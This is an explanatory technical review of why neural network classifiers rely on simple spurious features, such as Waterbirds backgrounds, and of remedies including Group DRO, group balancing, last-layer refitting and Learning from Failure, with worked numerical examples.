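# Methods that make neural networks use more than the simplest predictive feature

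## Why do neural networks settle on the easiest cue?

A neural network classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into a label such as "waterbird". Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a set of examples correctly. Most such sets contain several clues to the label. For example, a photograph of a duck shows a bill and webbed feet, and usually water. Networks trained in the standard way tend to rely on whichever clue is easiest to extract and neglect harder ones that predict the label just as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. This is harmless as long as the easy clue still predicts the label. When it stops doing so, accuracy can fall to the level of guessing or below. Conventional tests don't reveal this weakness because their data come from the same distribution as the training data.

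The standard way of training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the prediction is wrong, ERM looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch, and makes a small change in that direction. Every example counts equally in the average loss, so a rule that fails on a few unusual examples raises the average only slightly.

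A core feature is a property of the input that keeps predicting the label when the data distribution shifts; a spurious feature predicts the label in training but not under the shift of interest. The labelled training distribution is the source, and the distribution on which people will use the model is the target. Data from any distribution other than the training one are out-of-distribution (OOD). To measure reliance on a spurious feature, researchers sort the examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and report worst-group accuracy:

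$$\min_{g}\ \Pr\left(f_\theta(x)=y \mid \text{group } g\right).$$

### Waterbirds, worked through

The most common test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the resulting training counts:

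| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that uses only the background, answering "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. It misclassifies only the 240 images of landbirds over water or waterbirds over land, but these make up two whole groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

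A real network does better than that, but it still makes many errors on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with pretrained weights and trained it by ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same training gave 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. The Waterbirds network must partly use the bird, because a network that used only the background would score 0% on the worst group. But it gets the rare training images right without learning a rule that carries over to new images of the same kind.

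The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so the background-only rule would score 50% on it. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by their training proportions, which is why a network with such a weak group can still average 97%.

### How far the bias goes

Waterbirds doesn't show whether the network neglects the bird because the bird is hard to recognise or because the background is easier. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets that separate the two explanations. They call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature permits.

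Their synthetic data use two kinds of coordinate. In a linear coordinate, negative examples lie on one side of zero and positive examples on the other, so one cut separates them. In a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in k bands along the axis, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. One dataset has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 five-slab, and each predicts the label perfectly on its own. An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit, which is the simple feature, on top of a small colour photograph. Images in one class pair the digit 0 with an automobile, and images in the other pair the digit 1 with a truck.

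To find out which feature a trained network uses, they randomised one feature at a time. For example, they replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the dataset, which broke the digit's link to the label but left the photograph unchanged. Performance should drop to chance if the network depends on the digit and stay the same if it doesn't use the digit. They tested four image architectures this way. With random digits, the score fell to about 0.5, which is chance on their scale. With random photographs, it stayed at 1.00 and even the raw output scores were essentially identical, which shows that the networks did not give the photograph even a small weight.

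Difficulty alone does not explain this. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% when trained only on the photographs, and networks trained on the slab coordinates without the linear one reached 100%. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other optimisers, activation functions, dropout and weight penalties, and in one run that set 249 complex features against the single simple one.

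Networks also preferred the simple feature when it was the worse predictor. In one dataset, the linear coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the 7-slab coordinates allowed 100%. Even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings, networks still relied on the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution. This is a stronger finding than the usual account of shortcut learning, in which the bias lowers accuracy only when the distribution shifts.

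Ensembles and adversarial training, two popular remedies, also failed. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and combines their predictions, which should help if their errors differ. On data where the linear coordinate allowed 75% accuracy, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member had learned the same linear rule and made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help on data made only of equally simple features, where different members used different coordinates. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered by small worst-case perturbations, raised accuracy under such perturbations on MNIST-CIFAR from roughly zero to 98% or more, but the networks still did not use the photograph.

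Shah and colleagues did change the result when they started training from a network that already relied on slab features. The network kept some of that reliance, although it also learned to use the linear coordinate. A network's initial weights may therefore matter more than how it is trained, at least in this setting.

These datasets were built to have sharply separated features. For natural images, "makes no use of it whatsoever" is too strong, as the 60% on Waterbirds shows, but a milder version does seem to hold. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). It found that standard vision networks rely on non-core features in natural image datasets more than the data's statistics justify. A network can favor a more available feature over a more predictive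 one, which agrees with the 95%-versus-100% result.

### What happens during training

A two-number model gives the basic intuition. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers an input with two coordinates, $\beta_c y$ for the core feature and $\beta_s a$ for the spurious one. The label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each +1 or −1 and agree with probability $\alpha$. The strengths $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how loud each signal is. For a linear model, the spurious feature wins when

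$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c.$$

Starting from zero weights, the first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its coordinate and the label. This average is $\beta_c$ for the core feature and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ for the spurious one. With 95% agreement between the spurious feature and the label, as in Waterbirds, $2\alpha-1$ is 0.90. The first step therefore gives the background a larger weight than the bird if the background signal is more than about 1.11 times as strong. The 5% of counterexamples raise this threshold only slightly, from 1 to about 1.11.

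LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that in one setting the core feature does not catch up with a shortcut that gets ahead early. The label in their data is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs, so neither input alone reveals it. A third input agrees with the label in most examples (the majority) and disagrees in a fraction λ of them (the minority). In a two-layer network trained with ordinary SGD, the weights on the third input grow exponentially fast and soon dominate. By then the network classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence. The logistic loss, a standard classification loss, has almost no gradient on such examples, so learning slows down while the XOR feature is still weak. At a sample size that would be enough to learn XOR without the third input, accuracy tends to 100% on the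 majority and to 0% on the minority.

The theorem requires λ to shrink as the number of inputs grows, so that counterexamples become vanishingly rare. For a constant λ, the paper offers only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network instead eventually learns XOR too, in separate neurons, while keeping the spurious feature. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such a recovery. Once the shortcut has saturated, the examples that fit it contribute little gradient, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the few counterexamples. In sufficiently capable models, that can be enough to overcome the bias. The shortcut saturates in both accounts, but what happens next differs, and the main reason seems to be the share of counterexamples.

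Rare counterexamples are only part of the problem, because training on easy and hard examples together can widen the accuracy gap between them even when both are equally common. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, combined two image-classification tasks of unequal difficulty into one, with equal numbers of examples and no correlation between task and label. The easy task was telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard one was telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. A network trained on both tasks at once had a larger accuracy gap between them than networks trained on each task separately.

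### Complete and incomplete correlation

A correlation between the spurious feature and the label is incomplete if a few training examples break it, as 240 do in Waterbirds. It is complete if none do, as in MNIST-CIFAR, where every 0 is paired with an automobile. The training data can be used to tell which feature determines the label only if the correlation is incomplete.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a convenient way to see this. They treat a learner as a compressor that picks the model with the shortest total description, $L + N D$. Here $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D$ the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A spurious model has a small $L_s$ and a larger $D_s$; a robust one has a large $L_r$ and a smaller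 $D_r$. Setting the totals equal gives the amount of data at which the robust model becomes the better choice:

$$N^{*}=\frac{L_r-L_s}{D_s-D_r}.$$

In Waterbirds, knowing the background leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label, or about 1,170 bits (less than 150 bytes) over 4,795 images. An ideal compressor would switch from the background to the bird only if a rule that perfectly separates landbirds from waterbirds took fewer than 1,170 bits more to describe than a rule that separates land from water. That is a small margin, although a learner that already contains relevant knowledge needs fewer bits.

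Under complete correlation, both models fit every label, so $D_s$ equals $D_r$ and the denominator is zero. No amount of data is enough, because each additional photograph of a waterbird on water is equally good evidence for both rules.

The two-number model behaves the same way. If the data contains some counterexamples, a linear classifier trained for long enough gradually shifts toward using only the core coordinate, because only that coordinate separates all the examples. If there are no counterexamples, the classifier weights both coordinates in proportion to their strengths, however long it trains. If the spurious coordinate is stronger, it then misclassifies every example where the two coordinates conflict.

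*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with the label "bird", which could refer to the bird shape or to the blue sky behind it. If both predict the training labels equally well, the same data would support a task in which the sky was the right answer. People know that shape is the "core" feature, but nothing in the training set shows this. A better optimiser or a different architecture can change which rule the network learns, but not which one is correct. Training many different predictors is not enough either, since diversity alone provably cannot guarantee generalisation.

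More data can also be risky in the incomplete case. Marty and colleagues also gave their handwritten digits a watermark from a bank of patterns specific to each data source. These patterns are highly predictive but complicated to memorise. Their theory predicts that a learner will ignore the patterns while data are scarce and adopt them once data are plentiful, and their trained networks did so. Simplicity bias protects against this sort of cue, which is one reason not to remove the bias entirely.

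### The benchmarks

Four datasets with labelled groups recur throughout this literature. The counts are those of LaBonte and colleagues and Sagawa and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
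| MultiNLI | does one sentence entail, contradict or stay neutral to another? | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
| CivilComments | toxic online comment or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without such a mention |

MNIST-CIFAR, the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, is the standard case of complete correlation. Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumour, from several hospitals. The model trains on images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another, where staining and equipment differ. In UrbanCars, city cars and country cars appear with two spurious features, a matching background and a matching nearby object, so a method can stop a model from relying on one while making it rely more on the other.

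CivilComments comes in two versions. The one in the table merges all identities into a single attribute and has four groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the other, which has 16 overlapping groups for eight identities. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

Waterbirds is also a cleaner test of shortcut learning than the other three, because its background alone predicts most labels. In CelebA only 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone, and much of the error comes from the rarity of blond hair. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sorted twelve datasets by type of shift. They classed Waterbirds and CelebA as spurious correlations but MultiNLI and CivilComments as imbalance. A gain on those two text datasets is therefore weaker evidence that a method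 has stopped a network from relying on a shortcut.

### What extra information a method can use

If the training labels cannot show which feature is core, a method has to rely on something else. The methods differ mostly in what they rely on and the drawbacks of doing so.

- Group labels on every training example. They show directly where the model fails, but somebody has to know the spurious attribute in advance and annotate it. For toxic comments, as Liu and colleagues point out, that means marking every demographic identity each comment mentions.
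- Group labels on a validation set only. Researchers use these to choose settings such as the learning rate, or to refit a small part of the model.
- Rare counterexamples without group labels. A method may try to find them by itself, for instance among the examples a first model gets wrong. Under complete correlation there are none to find.
- Several training environments, such as different hospitals. A cue whose relation to the label varies between them is probably spurious.
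- Unlabeled target data. Inputs on which the cues conflict reveal that two rules differ, though not which of them is right.
- A few labels from the target distribution, enough to choose between candidate models.

A method can use such information during training or only afterwards, and Teney and colleagues argue for the latter. They train a set of models that rely on different features, using ordinary training data, and then choose between them. A small OOD validation set or an expert's inspection is enough to make the choice. An ordinary validation set doesn't work for this, because a model that relies entirely on the shortcut does well on it.

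On Waterbirds, a method that uses only validation labels still has most of the evidence on the hardest group, waterbirds on land. The validation set has balanced backgrounds and contains 133 of these images, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to make comparisons between methods more stable, and warned that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with the skewed validation set that most practitioners would have.

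The choice of method also depends on whether the training data contain counterexamples to the correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) altered Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI so that no counterexamples remained, and supplied unlabeled target data instead. Methods that depend on finding or upweighting a minority of counterexamples cannot work in that setting. Conversely, LaBonte and colleagues report that methods built for complete correlation do worse than theirs on the original datasets, which contain a few counterexamples.

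## If the groups are labelled, does giving them equal weight solve the problem?

If every training image is labelled with its background as well as its bird, training can give the rare groups more weight, or minimise the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both approaches raise worst-group accuracy a lot on the standard benchmarks. However, they can fail if the network memorises the rare examples, and they only protect against reliance on attributes that someone has labelled.

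### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it in 2019, replaces the average loss with the largest group loss. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest item. The second form is easier to train with, since the weights can shift gradually. An earlier algorithm jumped to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable. Theirs works as follows:

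1. Start with equal weights, $q_g = 1/m$ for $m$ groups.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take an SGD step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight, and return to step 2.

Here are three rounds with invented losses for the Waterbirds groups. Each round updates all four groups at once to keep the arithmetic short, and $\eta_q$ is 1, large enough to make the changes easy to see.

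| Group | Start | Loss 1 | Weight 1 | Loss 2 | Weight 2 | Loss 3 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.5 | 0.057 |
| Landbird on water | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.231 | 0.7 | 0.197 | 0.9 | 0.284 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.514 | 1.1 | 0.655 | 0.4 | 0.573 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.4 | 0.089 | 0.5 | 0.086 |

In the first round, the waterbirds on land get 0.25 × e^1.6 = 1.238. The four products sum to 2.408, so their new weight is 1.238/2.408 = 0.514. By the third round, the network has improved on this group, and some weight moves to the landbirds on water. The waterbirds on land still have the largest weight because each weight depends on the sum of all past losses. Under ERM, this group's 56 images would have 1.2% of the total weight.

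The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

### What happens when the network fits everything

An overparameterised network can fit every training example. Once it does, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so the average loss, which ERM minimises, and the worst group's loss, which Group DRO minimises, are both close to zero. The network is then near-optimal for both methods, even if it does badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

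Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to stop the network from getting that far. One was a much stronger L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss and so discourages large weights. They raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the images or three passes through the text. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

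| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation alone makes ERM worse on the image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, ERM leaves the rare ones misclassified because they add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the training set, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

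Without strong regularisation, Group DRO does no better than ERM, according to the paper's summary. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points even when both methods fitted every training image. The two methods reach the same final training loss by different paths, and the path seems to have mattered here.

Even a regularised network generalises less well from small groups. In the Waterbirds run with the strong penalty, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, their best setting, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6%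 to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Is simple balancing enough?

Simpler methods use the same labels. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's frequency, so in Waterbirds one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Oversampling draws the rare examples more often, which has the same effect on average. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795.

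Groups with equal weight can still have different losses, because some are harder than others. If the loss is convex, some set of weights always reproduces the Group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. If the loss is non-convex, such weights may not exist. In a counterexample by Sagawa and colleagues with two examples, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the two losses leaves one example with a loss of 1.0.

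In practice the difference is often small. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave each method 50 random combinations of training settings and ran each combination five times. Their version of reweighting changes the sampling probabilities, so it is oversampling in the terms used above. They also balanced classes alone, which needs no group labels during training. The worst-group accuracies were:

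| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class oversampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group oversampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

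Among the three methods that train with group labels, the only statistically significant difference was Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI, where negation words appear in just 7% of sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, since subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to remove it. Class subsampling did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, possibly because it can discard most of a rare group by chance.

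ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured with standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings, including ERM's, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy dropped by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for group oversampling, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. All of these drops are larger than the 7-point gap between ERM and Group DRO in the table. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training it, and methods described as needing no group labels have usually relied on them to choose settings.

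Equal weights aren't necessarily the best ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each training example, guided by a held-out set with group labels. Weights rose for the minority groups and generally fell for majority groups that fit the spurious correlation, but worst-group accuracy improved while the groups still had unequal weight.

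### Why reweighting fades and discarding data doesn't

Group subsampling was the only method in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison that hardly needed regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, it lost 1.5 points on average, while group oversampling lost 12 and Group DRO 10.3.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the network's score for the correct answer over the wrong one. When $m$ is more than a few units, this is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

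$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln 62, or about 4.1. But a network that already classifies every example correctly can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. As it does so, the margins grow without limit while the reduction stays at 4.1, so the weight matters less and less.

A linear classifier trained this way ends up at the max-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This boundary depends on where those examples are, not on their weights. Subsampling removes some examples, which can move the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory for fixed weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends it to weights that change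 during training, as in Group DRO, if they eventually converge.

Real networks behave similarly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs followed the weights, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, as expected from a method that keeps the scores from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores in this way and did not help.

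This explains why the group weights stop mattering, but not why the network settles on the background. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that the network memorises as little as possible. If it uses the background, it has to memorise only the few images whose background doesn't match the bird, which may be fewer than the images it would have to memorise because the bird is hard to recognise. In their linear model, the squared size of the model's weights grows with the number of minority examples if it uses the spurious feature, and with the number of *all* examples if it uses the core feature. Training tends towards the solution with smaller weights. Their proof that worst-group error then reaches at least two thirds requires a majority share above 99.9%, so it doesn't apply directly to Waterbirds,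 but their experiments show the same pattern with smaller majorities.

In those experiments, widening a small ResNet trained on CelebA with the reweighted loss lowered average error but raised worst-group error, from 25.6% for the narrowest network to more than 60% once the network fitted every training image. With subsampling, larger networks had lower average and worst-group error, and worst-group error fell to 15.1% using 3.4% of the data. On this account, subsampling works because it removes the majority examples that made the core feature harder to use.

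Reweighting does help early in training, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all the distinctions about equally well by step 70. In their mathematical model, both losses eventually lead to the same solution. Their experiment concerns rare classes and has no spurious feature, but early stopping would preserve the minority's early gains.

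Oversampling with early stopping also resembles subsampling more literally, because it can leave out much of the data. If each of CelebA's four groups supplies a quarter of the draws, one pass of 162,770 draws shows the network each blond man about 29 times and leaves out more than half of the women who aren't blond.

Two later papers make the choice between reweighting and subsampling less clear-cut. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that oversampling and reweighting by class can make worst-group accuracy collapse during fine-tuning. Discarding part of the majority class and then oversampling within the remaining data beat oversampling, reweighting and subsampling alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it did not beat subsampling on CelebA.

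Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the case where only the final layer is trained, usually on too few examples for comfort but too many to fit perfectly. Weights keep their effect there, but the inverse-frequency weight is too small. For two classes, squared loss and idealised data, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

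where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and common class and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the weight should be 7 instead of the usual 4. Weighting then beats subsampling, which leaves only two examples per feature. If $\delta$ is more than twice the rare class's share, no weight is large enough to balance the errors.

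### New features, or a different use of the old ones?

A network could improve on its worst group by learning better bird features, or by giving more weight to the bird features it already had. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, separated the two by refitting only the final layer of each trained network on a held-out set with equal-sized groups. If Group DRO had produced better features, it should have kept its lead over ERM after the refit.

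Group-robust training made little difference to the features the networks learned. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO before the final layer was refitted, and 91.1% and 90% afterwards. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Early stopping also made little difference to the features, which suggests that late in training the final layer puts more weight on the spurious feature while information about the core feature remains available.

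On Waterbirds this is partly because the pretrained network could already recognise birds. A ResNet-50 that had never seen the Waterbirds training images reached 88.2% with a refitted final layer, so the dataset is a weak test of whether a method learns new features. The other datasets are more informative because training did improve the features there, but ERM improved them about as much as Group DRO did.

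If Group DRO only improves the final layer, refitting that layer should work equally well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected more than refitting did, but took more computation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Izmailov and colleagues, because Group DRO was given the whole training set, while refitting was given a small subset with the same number of minority examples. On one version of a toy dataset, Group DRO still misclassified about half the minority examples and lost accuracy on the majority.

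Some newer methods use the group labels to change the features directly. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average feature vector of each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a background direction, and the difference between landbirds and waterbirds on the same background gives a bird direction. They add a penalty to the worst-group loss that turns the classifier away from the background direction and towards the bird direction. They report 91.2% on Waterbirds against 78.6% for Group DRO, but they took the Group DRO figure from an earlier benchmark, and Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for a well-tuned version in 2019. On the other three image datasets in their table, the gain over Group DRO was between 0.5 and 2.4 points.

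### Where group labels stop helping

All these methods depend on having the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that did worse for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex didn't help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

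A rough proxy for a missing group label can be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is a very good proxy for gender in celebrity photographs, and most unlabelled attributes won't have such a good one. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, which is meant to relax the labelling requirement by also letting the weights vary between examples within a group.

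Equal weighting is harder with several spurious attributes, because each attribute with two values doubles the number of groups. If two attributes each disagreed with the label in 5% of images, independently, both would disagree in 0.25% of images, or about three of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set. Subsampling all eight groups to that size would leave about 24 images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) raises this objection, and adds that even when only one group is small, its few images cover its variety poorly, however much weight they get.

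Wrong labels also do disproportionate damage. If annotators mislabel 1% of the landbirds on land as waterbirds, about 35 images join the 56 real waterbirds on land and receive the same large weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that an earlier remedy for label noise loses much of its benefit when the noise affects all of training and not just the last stage.

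Balancing also relies on the correlation disappearing in the target data. In the tuned runs by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA, which is a pure loss if the target data resemble the training data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied groups whose true outcome rates differ. Weights that made group and outcome independent caused the model to miss more real positives in the group with the higher rate. That group's predicted log-odds fell by 0.26 when it was the minority but by only 0.07 when it was the majority.

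These methods fail when the background is completely correlated with the label, because the two groups in which the background would predict the wrong label are empty. Reweighting would have to divide by zero, and subsampling to the smallest group would leave no data. Group DRO can still run on the two groups that exist, but a classifier that uses only the background has a low loss on both.

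## Can a model's own mistakes replace group labels?

A network that classifies birds by their background misclassifies waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its mistakes therefore point to the minority groups, even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds. Several methods use one network to find these mistakes, then train a second network with more weight on those examples. This raises worst-group accuracy a lot, but the two best-known methods still need group labels to choose their settings, and most of the gain disappears without those labels.

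### Learning from Failure

The idea depends on the network learning the spurious feature first. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. After training on data where colour and digit matched 99% of the time, a network recognised 50.3% of digits in test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% after training without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the misleading cue, the correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97% against 100%). When colour was the misleading cue, the loss on images that fit the correlation quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only later.

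Learning from Failure (LfF) uses this gap by training two networks side by side. The first should rely on the easy cue as much as possible, so it minimises the generalised cross-entropy

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one with $p = 0.01$ keeps only 10%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples that fit the first rule it found.

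The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE) but weights each example by its relative difficulty:

$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)+\mathrm{CE}_{\text{second}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label of a waterbird on land a probability of 5%, and the second network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a landbird on land, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is 0.04, so the waterbird counts about 19 times as much.

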